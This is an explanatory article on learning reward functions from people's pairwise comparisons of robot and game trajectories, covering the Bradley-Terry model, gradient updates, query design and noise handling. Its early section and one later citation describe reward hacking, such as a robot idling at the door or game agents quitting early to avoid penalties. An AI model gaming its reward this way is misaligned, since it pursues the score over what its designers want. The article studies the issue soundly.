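# Learning a reward function from pairwise trajectory comparisons, with no online learning loop

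## What is being learned when a person compares two trajectories?

Preference-based reward learning is a machine learning technique for working out what a person wants a robot or program to do. The person watches two recordings of its behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm fits a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, so that the recordings the person picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers can then use the formula to train the robot or program without anyone having to judge every move. Early versions came from robotics and video-game research. Chatbot developers use a closely related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

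### A robot in a room

A robot might have to cross a room without passing close to a vase. At each moment, the robot's *state* consists of its position, its speed and the vase's location. The robot takes an *action*, such as turning left or driving forward, and arrives in a new state. The whole sequence of states and actions as it crosses the room is a *trajectory*, written τ. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, often one or two seconds of video. The robot's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state.

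A *reward function* r gives every pair of state and action a number for how desirable it is, and the *return* R(τ) is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory τ. Suppose r gives +5 for reaching the far wall, −0.1 for every step, and another −1 for every step within half a metre of the vase. A robot that drives straight past the vase in 20 steps, four of them within half a metre of it, has a return of 5 − 2 − 4 = −1. A robot that goes round in 30 steps and stays more than half a metre away has a return of 5 − 3 = 2. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high average return.

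Standard definitions, such as the one in Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Many researchers drop this factor for short clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dropped it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and noted that doing so assumes the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip.

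### Why not write the reward down?

The three numbers above are guesses, though they look reasonable. Suppose the same robot is in a narrow room, where every route passes within half a metre of the vase for ten steps. Crossing in 20 steps now returns 5 − 2 − 10 = −7, while standing at the door until a 60-step limit runs out returns −6, so a well-trained robot will stand at the door. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward through behaviour that the person does not want. Kaufmann and colleagues list similar real cases, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

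Designers can patch such holes, but doing so takes a good deal of knowledge about the task, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). The choice of reward also affects how quickly the agent learns. For some tasks, even a first reward function is hard to write. Christiano and colleagues give the example of scrambling an egg, where the designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

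Human preferences can differ from the ranking given by a reasonable hand-written reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a small study in which five volunteers compared pairs of robot clips. For some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, even though the screen showed both returns, because a high-return clip can look clumsy or indirect.

An alternative to comparisons is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's demonstration of the task. This requires somebody who can do the task. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots, where the goal concerns the swarm as a whole. An expert can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what that robot should do, but can often tell which of two attempts came out better. Kaufmann and colleagues mention another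 problem, which is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like a machine to adopt.

Another alternative is to ask people to score each trajectory. Researchers generally assume that comparing is easier than scoring, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives that assumption as the reason comparisons are so widespread. Some evidence supports it. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robot tasks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants frequently gave different ratings to trajectories with comparable returns. Some of this variation may come from raters noticing real differences that the return leaves out. Policies trained on these ratings still did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated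 ratings.

Perhaps the better argument for comparisons is that the rater can judge each clip against the other. With numerical ratings, whether a clip deserves a six or a seven depends on what the rater considers a five, and that can drift over an afternoon. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, whereas a rating on a ten-point scale can carry a little over three.

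### Estimating the reward and training the policy

Learning from comparisons involves two tasks that the literature often treats as one. *Reward estimation* fits a reward function to a *preference dataset*, the stored list of compared pairs with the answer to each, much as a spam filter is fitted to labelled emails. *Policy training* uses reinforcement learning to produce a policy with a high return under the fitted reward function, and this usually requires the robot, or a simulation of it, to act.

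Kaufmann and colleagues describe learning the reward and training the policy as decoupled, and they see practical benefits in this. Researchers can learn the reward with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own, and the policy can train on behaviour that nobody has labelled. Their generic algorithm still alternates between the two tasks. In this *online learning loop*, the current policy acts, a person judges some of the new behaviour, the algorithm updates the reward and the policy, and the cycle repeats. *Offline* methods use only trajectories that already exist. Because the survey includes only interactive, online methods, a newcomer could easily mistake the loop for part of the definition.

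Estimating a reward function from comparisons doesn't require an online learning loop, but training a policy on that reward function may, because the policy can produce behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

### From returns to choices

To fit a reward function to answers, the algorithm needs a rule connecting returns with choices. People make mistakes and change their minds, so the usual rule gives a probability. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

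P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Under the original reward for the room, the direct route past the vase has a return of −1. Three detours that keep clear of the vase compare with it as follows.

| Detour | Return | Difference from direct route | Probability that the person prefers the detour |
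|---|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 steps | 0 | 1 | about 0.73 |
| 30 steps | 2 | 3 | about 0.95 |

Under the model, a person is equally likely to choose either of two trajectories with equal returns. If the returns differ by 3, the person chooses the trajectory with the higher return about 95% of the time.

In practice, the algorithm knows the person's answers but not the returns, so it has to infer the reward function from the answers. It starts with a reward function whose adjustable numbers are arbitrary, measures how badly that function predicts the answers (the *loss*), and improves the numbers by *gradient steps*. The gradient is the list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes as each number changes. A gradient step moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, if the loss is (x − 3)² and x is 1, the slope is −4. Subtracting 0.1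 times the slope moves x to 1.4 and cuts the loss from 4 to 2.56. Many small steps bring x close to 3. For the robot, the adjustable numbers might include the penalty for being near the vase, and the loss is calculated from the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

### Pork, robots and video games

Ernst Zermelo proposed the Bradley–Terry model for chess in the late 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper as an independent rediscovery. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traced his interest to sensory testing, where people judge tastes and smells, which have no natural scale of measurement. In the original form, each item i has a positive "worth" πᵢ, and item i beats item j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting each worth to e raised to the item's return gives the sigmoid formula above.

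In an example from 1952, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs fed three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. When the diets' estimated worths are scaled to add up to 1, diet 1 gets 0.05 from the first judge's answers and 0.53 from the second's. Pooling the answers gives it 0.25, and the test then finds no clear difference between the diets, even though each judge had marked preferences. A reward function fitted to several people's pooled answers can hide their preferences in the same way.

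A trajectory's score has to be computed from what the trajectory contains, because a robot can produce endlessly many trajectories and hardly ever repeats one, so they can't each be given a separate score. Comparing one pair then also helps to score trajectories that nobody has compared. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues grouped a robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations, described each trajectory by the share of time spent in each situation, and learned a weight for every share. They fitted the weights so that preferred trajectories would outscore the others by a margin, without using Bradley-Terry probabilities. In a simulated maze, their robot reached the goal after showing the expert an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's preferences directly and learned no weights. The follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012),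 chose the next demonstration more carefully and needed about two dozen rankings on two small control problems. The expert in these experiments was a programmed rule.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state, ten or twenty steps long in most tasks, and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. Using the same starting state makes the comparison fair, because if one robot began beside the vase and the other by the door, a preference might reflect the starting position more than the driving. It also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

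One method learns a policy from the answers. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory is closer, on average, to those the target policy would produce from the same start. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each answer. Depending on the researcher's model, the answer "the left one is better" can be evidence about a policy, about the value of whole trajectories, or about a reward for single states and actions.

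Wilson and colleagues tried the method on four standard control problems, including balancing a bicycle and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones. On the bicycle and on a two-link swinging robot, choosing the questions helped only slightly. The algorithm learned the target policy on all four problems even with random questions, which it drew without using any earlier answer, so they could have been listed in advance. The evidence is limited because an automated expert that knew the target policy gave all the answers. Christiano and colleagues remark that the method was never tested with real human feedback.

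In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of one to two seconds, which generally began from different states. They used deep neural networks for the reward and the policy, replacing the short lists of weights. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function. Acting, comparing and fitting all ran at the same time, each feeding the next, so the best-known version of the method included an online learning loop.

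Language-model developers began using the method in 2019. The basic recipe in Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. In this recipe, reward estimation finishes before policy training starts.

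## How is the question put to a person?

The algorithm learns what a person wants only from their answers when asked which of two clips is better, so the wording of the question and the permitted answers both matter.

### One query, from screen to record

Christiano and colleagues published the instructions they gave their contractors, who knew nothing about the algorithm. The contractor watches two clips and selects the one in which "better things happen", judging only by events visible in the clip. Contractors also receive a short guide to what counts as better. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they first compare how far the robot's centre moves to the right, and consider its height only if the clips are nearly tied. In the video game Pong, getting the ball past the opponent's paddle is good and letting it past one's own is bad. The contractor answers with an arrow key, and the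 program stores the two clips with a label that divides a weight of 1 between them.

| Answer | Key | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
| The left clip is better | left | (1, 0) |
| The right clip is better | right | (0, 1) |
| Tie | up | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Can't tell | down | none, and the pair is dropped |

During fitting, a half-half label pulls the two estimated returns towards each other, while a dropped pair has no effect. Labels don't record the rater's reasons or the strength of the preference, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

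The contractors' guide for Hopper is close to a reward function written in words. The researchers wanted to check the trained robots against a known score, so the contractors had to judge by roughly the same standard. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the guide put standing upright first, and human answers worked better than answers that a program generated from the true reward. The researchers credit that instruction for the difference. Part of a fitted reward function may therefore come from whoever wrote the guide.

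Raters also need to understand the task. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting feedback from crowdworkers, the minimum is ten minutes, and raters also get five example answers from an expert. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), 50 people first controlled the agent in a delivery task, in episodes that each taught one or two concepts. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs.

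### Ties and forced choices

Researchers disagree about which answers to allow. The delivery study offered both "same" and "can't tell", and excluded the "can't tell" answers from its analysis. *Uni-RLHF* has a single "equal" button for clips that perform similarly and for raters who can't decide, so a half-half label from that button could mean either. *PAWS* (2026) has no tie option, so its ten labellers had to choose a winner in each of 50 pairs per task.

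A forced choice between two equal clips is close to a coin toss. The Bradley-Terry model expects this, but the label is still noise. In 2019 Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, treated "About Equal" as a third answer with its own probability. They added a number δ for the smallest difference in return that a person notices:

P(τ₁ preferred) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) − δ)

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(τ₁ preferred) × P(τ₂ preferred)

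The formula for τ₂ is the same with the two returns swapped, and setting δ to 0 gives the ordinary model. With δ = 1, if two routes past the vase have equal returns, the probability of "about equal" is 0.46 and that of each route is 0.27. If the returns differ by 3, the probabilities are 0.88 for the better route, 0.10 for "about equal" and 0.02 for the worse route. On a simulated driving task, adding the extra option reduced the average simulated user's wrong answers from 3.5 to 1.7, with nine answers of "About Equal".

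### Time and clip length

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. They answered 700 queries for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

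Human answers were usually a little less useful than error-free answers generated by a program. On the robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as program-generated feedback to equally efficient, except on Ant, where it did better. On Atari, human feedback often did about as well as program-generated feedback that used 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at uneven rates that concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

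Each longer clip helped more than a shorter one but less per frame, probably because the answer concerns the whole clip. If a 50-step clip wins, the algorithm learns something about the total reward but not which steps earned it. Very short clips saved little time because raters needed a while to understand the scene. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. When they tried single frames on the robot tasks, they found they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

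The best clip length depends on the task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, in which people rated single clips, found 50 steps of Hopper too short to judge. It limited clips to 200 steps because much longer ones make the reward harder to learn. Participants rated 274 clips in a session of about an hour, including instructions and practice.

Comparisons also take longer when more is happening on screen. For *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), five people ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations by how realistic they looked. The average time per ranking rose from 0.7 seconds in scenes with the fewest road users to 42.1 seconds in scenes with the most. At that pace, one person would need about 633 days to label the preference data the researchers used.

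### Clips that start in different places

Unlike Wilson and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the environment, so their paired clips almost never began in the same state. This makes a person's answer harder to interpret. Suppose one five-step clip begins with the robot beside the vase. The robot backs away and spends only two steps within half a metre of it, for a return of −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. In the other clip, the robot stands idle in the middle of the floor for five steps, for a return of −0.5. Many people would prefer the first clip because the robot moves away from the vase. An algorithm that assumes people judge by summed reward would then underestimate the penalty for being near the vase or overestimate the penalty for standing idle.

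The instructions given to contractors dealt with part of this problem. Contractors were to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including whether it had more lives or had reached a later level, and to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip began. The method still worked on most tasks.

Researchers who control the simulator can avoid the problem by starting both segments in a pair from the same state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) did this for 500 pairs in a delivery task, where most segments lasted three actions. With a fixed set of recordings, this is possible only if the agent happened to pass through the same state more than once.

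Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing and hard to evaluate. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Agents trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, although agents trained on program-generated answers eventually performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

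In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that the reward fitted to human answers didn't capture fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but followed the game score well over 1,000 steps. This suggests that raters miss small differences in a clip but that their errors largely even out over a long game. The agents also learned from human demonstrations, so their success at Qbert doesn't show that comparisons alone would have been enough.

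### Comparisons against scores

People give more consistent comparisons than scores. Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons also work better when the answers are perfect, by replacing the rater with a program that either named the clip with the higher true return or gave the return itself. On the simulated robots, fitting the reward to comparisons worked much better. They attributed this to the scale of the returns, which a reward function fitted to comparisons doesn't have to match as long as it puts the clips in the right order. When fitting to returns of 1, 3 and 300, for example, a prediction of 250 for the third clip produces a squared error of 2,500. The algorithm will mainly work on reducing that error, even if the difference between 1 and 3 matters more for learning to walk.

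On Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the algorithm mostly predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and comparisons gave quite different results there, but neither was consistently better across games. Comparisons may therefore have done better on the robot tasks more because widely varying numbers are hard to fit than because comparisons are better in general.

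### A few hundred bits an hour

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that each person's preferences provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. At three to five seconds per answer, a person gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. Each answer carries at most one bit, so the upper limit is about 1,200 bits an hour. The real figure is lower because many answers are predictable. If the algorithm is 95% sure which clip will win, the answer carries about 0.29 bits on average. Adding a tie button raises the limit per answer only to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

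Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In some experiments, their program also created extra labelled pairs by assuming that a clip from a demonstration is better than a clip from the agent's early attempts. Using demonstrations again requires someone who can do the task well. In the game Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor, the automatic labels made the results worse.

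*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes recording how long each answer takes, which requires no extra effort from the rater. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, so response time contains some information about the strength of a preference, which a binary label leaves out. The traffic study shows that a slow answer may also mean the scene was crowded, so an algorithm would have to separate the two causes.

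### Choosing questions that people can answer

A question with an unpredictable answer may not be useful if the person can't tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, which starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To cut that range in half, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the two speeds look the same to a person.

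Bıyık and colleagues traced such questions to a popular selection rule called volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. They proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under this rule. In their replacement, the algorithm picks the question with the greatest *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

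Here H is uncertainty in bits, and w is the weight vector, a list of numbers that measure how much each property of a trajectory matters to the person. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weight vectors that are still plausible. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. If half of the plausible weight vectors make the person almost certain to choose the left trajectory and the other half the right, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is close to 0, so the gain is nearly 1 bit.

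Fifteen people tried both rules on simulated driving and object-throwing tasks, and twelve tried them with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the resulting rewards produced. If each question takes up something of value, such as the person's time, the algorithm should stop once no remaining question is worth asking.

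The next question depends on earlier answers, but the robot doesn't have to act between questions. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues chose each question from a fixed pool of 500,000 trajectory pairs that they generated in advance with random actions.

*CRED* (2026), a method that designs the environment as well as choosing the trajectories, is also meant to produce easy questions. In a study, 25 participants answered six queries per task and rated its questions 6.0 for ease of comparison, compared with 5.0 and 4.5 for two alternatives.

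### Groups and rankings

A person may find it easier to compare two styles of behaviour than two single runs. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Promptable Behaviors* with a simulated robot searching a house for an object. They estimated the weight a user gave to each of five objectives, including speed, safety and exploration. The user compared two groups of trajectories, each group produced with a different set of weights, and each answer ruled out some of the possible weights. The researchers then measured how closely the estimated weights matched weights chosen by experts, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match in direction.

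| Format | Answers | Trajectories to watch | Match with experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 |

With groups of two, 25 answers did better than 500 ordinary comparisons. But 25 such answers involve as many trajectories as 50 ordinary ones, so compared with the first row, grouping halves the number of answers people give but not the number of trajectories they view. The two formats also used different fitting procedures, which may account for some of the gap. In a separate test, people judged whether the resulting behaviour suited the intended situation. Groups of two scored 0.650 and single pairs 0.552, a much smaller difference than in the weights.

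*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) kept the time fixed instead. Expert users spent 21 minutes each with a tool for comparing groups and a standard pairwise tool. The group tool led to better policies in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the group tool would win at least seven sessions about 17% of the time even if each tool were equally likely to win a session.

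Another approach keeps one clip on screen for the next question. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares each new clip with either the previous clip or the best clip so far. A hundred answers then require 101 clips instead of 200. The algorithm assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. If each of four clips beats the one before, three answers determine the preferences for all six possible pairs. If the first clip beats the other three, comparing each new clip with the best so far gives only three pairs. On average, each answer produces about 1.39 labelled pairs when the comparison is with the previous clip, and about 2 when it is with the best.

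Thirty-five people tried these formats. Their average satisfaction was 2.20 out of 5 for ordinary pairs, 3.00 for comparison with the previous clip and 3.93 for comparison with the best. Participants said comparing with their favourite was convenient. After 800 answers, a real robot placing blocks had success rates of 34.4%, 41.0% and 50.5%, respectively, with the three formats.

The extra pairs add no information, because they follow from answers the person has already given. A reward function that assigns each clip a single return already ranks clips transitively. The improvement may come from faster fitting, as the researchers argue, or from asking more questions about good clips. One wrong answer can also produce several wrong labels, and the theoretical analysis assumes the rater never makes mistakes.

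### Answering in words

People can also say what they would change. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), users saw one trajectory at a time and gave a comment such as "move farther from the stove". The system represents trajectories and comments as lists of numbers in a shared space, and adds the two lists to get an imaginary, improved trajectory. It then fits the reward as if the user had preferred the imaginary trajectory to the real one. It also assumes that the user chose the most useful comment, so the imaginary trajectory should have a higher reward than those that other comments would have produced.

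Ten people gave 20 answers in each format, comments and comparisons, while a robot arm tried to pick up a spoon in a toy kitchen. Although users had to type their comments, each query took 11.3% less time than a comparison because they watched only one trajectory. Users rated the method 23.9% higher on average. Nine of the ten found comments time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

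Unlike pairwise comparisons, comments required the system to learn what they mean before anyone could use it. For the kitchen, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and about 500 sentences, and the system can handle only comments about objects in that training data.

It is also unclear how much effort language saves. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, compared a questionnaire, exhaustive pairwise comparison and free comments. Participants watched videos of the robot and then rated their workload. Average ratings of effort and frustration were lower for comments than for the questionnaire only after the researchers excluded one participant.

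## How does one answer change the reward function?

Each stored answer changes the reward function through a gradient step on the loss. The formula for the step is the same whether the reward function has three adjustable numbers or is a neural network with millions. It only requires the reward to be differentiable, meaning that the reward changes smoothly as those numbers change.

### From an answer to a gradient step

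Researchers call the adjustable numbers *parameters* and write them together as θ. For each stored pair, the algorithm uses the current reward function to calculate the Bradley-Terry probability

p = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)).

The label y is the weight that the stored answer gives to τ₁ (1, 0 or, for a tie, 0.5). The *likelihood* is the probability that the current reward function gives to all the stored answers together. If the answers are independent, it is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss. This is the *cross-entropy loss*, and each pair contributes

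L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If the person preferred τ₁, the answer's loss is −log p. An answer with a probability of 95% under the model adds 0.05 to the loss, and one with a probability of 5% adds 3.0.

The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). By the chain rule, the gradient of log p is therefore 1 − p times the gradient of the difference in returns. Reducing the loss means raising log p, so the step after a preference for τ₁ is

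θ ← θ + α(1 − p)(∇R(τ₁) − ∇R(τ₂)).

Here ∇R(τ) is the gradient of the return R(τ) with respect to the parameters, and α, the *learning rate*, is a small number that sets the step size. For labels y other than 1, y − p replaces 1 − p.

Suppose the designer of the robot in the room has fixed the reward for reaching the far wall at 5 and the penalty for each step at 0.1, but doesn't know the extra penalty c for each step near the vase. The algorithm starts with c = 0, so the direct route has a return of 3 and the 30-step detour has a return of 2. Under the model, a person prefers the detour with probability 0.27.

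The person prefers the detour. The detour's return doesn't depend on c, while the direct route's return falls by 4 when c rises by 1, so the difference between the gradients is 0 − (−4) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, c rises by 0.1 × 0.73 × 4, or about 0.29. The same answer now has a probability of 0.54, and a second step on it adds only 0.18 to c.

### Surprise and difference

The factor 1 − p measures how surprising the answer was. If the preferred trajectory's return was already higher by 3, the factor is 0.05 and the reward function hardly changes. If it was lower by 3, the factor is 0.95, about twenty times as large. The factor is 0.5 when the returns are equal and shrinks gradually as the preferred trajectory's return rises above the other's. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes too far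 when it says that the loss stops pushing two trajectories apart once the preferred one has the higher return.

The other factor, ∇R(τ₁) − ∇R(τ₂), is the direction that raises the preferred trajectory's return fastest relative to the other's. Anything that contributes equally to both returns cancels out. Both routes reach the far wall, so this answer would not change the reward for reaching it even if that reward were adjustable.

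*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of this second factor also matters in reward models that score text. These models turn each response into a long list of numbers, which a final layer converts into a score. For that layer, the length of the gradient is exactly 1 − p times the distance between the two responses' lists. Two computer programs that differ by one fatal bug have similar lists, so comparing them has little effect even if the model ranks them wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different lists, so they produce a large update. The paper's alternative loss, NormBT, divides each pair's contribution by its distance relative to a running average. This improved results by over 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

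The correction makes sense for carefully checked data, in which similar pairs are often hard to judge but have a clear answer. It could do harm with robot clips, because a person may be unable to tell two similar clips apart. Dividing by a small distance would then amplify the effect of a random answer.

### One answer, many steps

A return is a sum over steps, so its gradient is a sum too:

∇R(τ) = ∇r(s₁, a₁) + ∇r(s₂, a₂) + …

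An answer about a whole segment therefore pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred segment and pushes down the reward of every step in the other, with the same factor 1 − p. If a robot brushes past the vase in two steps of a 25-step segment and the person prefers the other segment, the update also pushes down the reward of the remaining 23 steps.

Much of this error cancels over many comparisons, because ordinary driving appears about equally often in winning and losing clips, while driving beside the vase appears mostly in losing ones. The error doesn't cancel when two things always occur together. If the robot slows down whenever it nears the vase, no number of answers can show whether people dislike it driving slowly or being near the vase.

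*PAWS* describes the remaining uncertainty as a mismatch between how the reward function is fitted and how it is used. The loss is the same whether a five-step segment with a return of 5 earns 1 at every step or 5 at one step and nothing at the others. Policy training usually uses the reward at each step, so it depends on how the return is divided among the steps, which the labels don't determine. The method in *PAWS* avoids this by using segment totals in policy training too.

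In a simulated box-closing task, Gao and colleagues found that a standard reward network gave nearly the same reward to every step of a segment, although the true reward varied. They then gave more weight to steps that closely resembled a step in one expert demonstration. With 100 answers, the success rate was 1.6% without this weighting and 46.8% with it. Other tasks improved less, from 32.8% to 45.2% for unplugging a peg and from 98.0% to 98.4% for pulling a lever. Some of the gain may come from information in the demonstration, which the standard network didn't have.

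Longer trajectories make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons of full trajectories and suggests that this difficulty caused the noise in its results.

Spreading credit can also help. Christiano and colleagues found that simulated robots trained on a reward fitted to 1,400 program-generated answers did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggest this may be because the fitted reward also favours behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which gives the robot earlier guidance.

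### Repeated passes over stored answers

With a fixed preference dataset, a typical training procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside some of the answered pairs, perhaps a fifth, for checking.
2. Give the parameters small random starting values.
3. Shuffle the other pairs and divide them into batches of, for example, 16.
4. For each batch, calculate both returns in every pair, average the 16 gradients and take one step.
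5. After the last batch, calculate the loss on the held-out pairs.
6. Return to step 3, unless the held-out loss has stopped improving for a set number of passes. In that case, stop and keep the parameters that gave the lowest held-out loss.

With 640 training pairs, one pass takes 40 gradient steps and 50 passes take 2,000. Every pass reuses the same 640 answers. Several passes help because each step is small and because an answer's effect depends on what the reward function has already learned from the others.

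The held-out pairs are used to decide when to stop training. If the network starts to memorise incidental details of particular clips, the training loss can keep falling while the held-out loss rises, which is called *overfitting*. *PAWS* stops according to the accuracy on held-out pairs or after a maximum number of steps. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, allowed up to 5,000 passes over 148 human answers about a simulated moon lander, and stopped after 50 passes without improvement. Developers of language models usually make only one pass, to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert.

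Held-out pairs are a weaker check if they share clips with the training pairs. For the Hopper robot, Muslimani and colleagues turned each person's 113 to 157 ratings into about 5,700 pairs on average. Splitting such pairs at random would put almost every clip in both the training and held-out sets. Holding out whole clips would be a stricter test.

### Dealing with mistakes and overfitting

Christiano and colleagues made several additions to the basic method after early experiments suggested that they helped.

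The researchers trained an *ensemble*, a group of separate networks, each on its own random sample of the stored answers. Each sample was as large as the dataset but drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. The researchers averaged the networks' rewards to get the final reward. They also used disagreement between the networks as a rough measure of uncertainty when choosing questions, although this made the results worse on some tasks.

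For each network, the researchers held out a fraction 1/e of the data, or about 37%, which is the share that a sample of this kind misses on average. They used the held-out answers to set the strength of *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. Without a penalty, a network that already ranks every stored pair correctly can keep lowering the loss by making its rewards larger. They adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio is a sign of overfitting, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. On some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

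They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P(τ₁ preferred) = 0.9 × σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) + 0.05.

In the ordinary model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in returns grows. But people can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. With the extra 5%, a very surprising answer has much less influence on the reward function. If the preferred clip's return is 6 lower than the other clip's, the factor that multiplies the gradient difference falls from almost 1 to 0.04.

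Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point or scale, so the last addition was to normalise each network's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. This put the networks on a common scale before averaging and gave the reinforcement-learning algorithm rewards of a predictable size.

The published experiments tested the effect of removing the ensemble or the L2 penalty. They didn't separately test the 10% assumption or the normalisation, so there is less evidence for those two.

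### Keeping many possible reward functions

Gradient steps produce a single estimate of the parameters. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability for every candidate reward function, and each answer reweights the candidates:

P(θ | answer) ∝ P(answer | θ) × P(θ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(θ), the *prior*, is the candidate's probability before the answer, and P(answer | θ) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer if that candidate is correct. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next answer.

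Suppose the robot's vase penalty c is 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely at first. The person chooses the 30-step detour over the direct route twice.

| Penalty c | Prior | Probability of the answer | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

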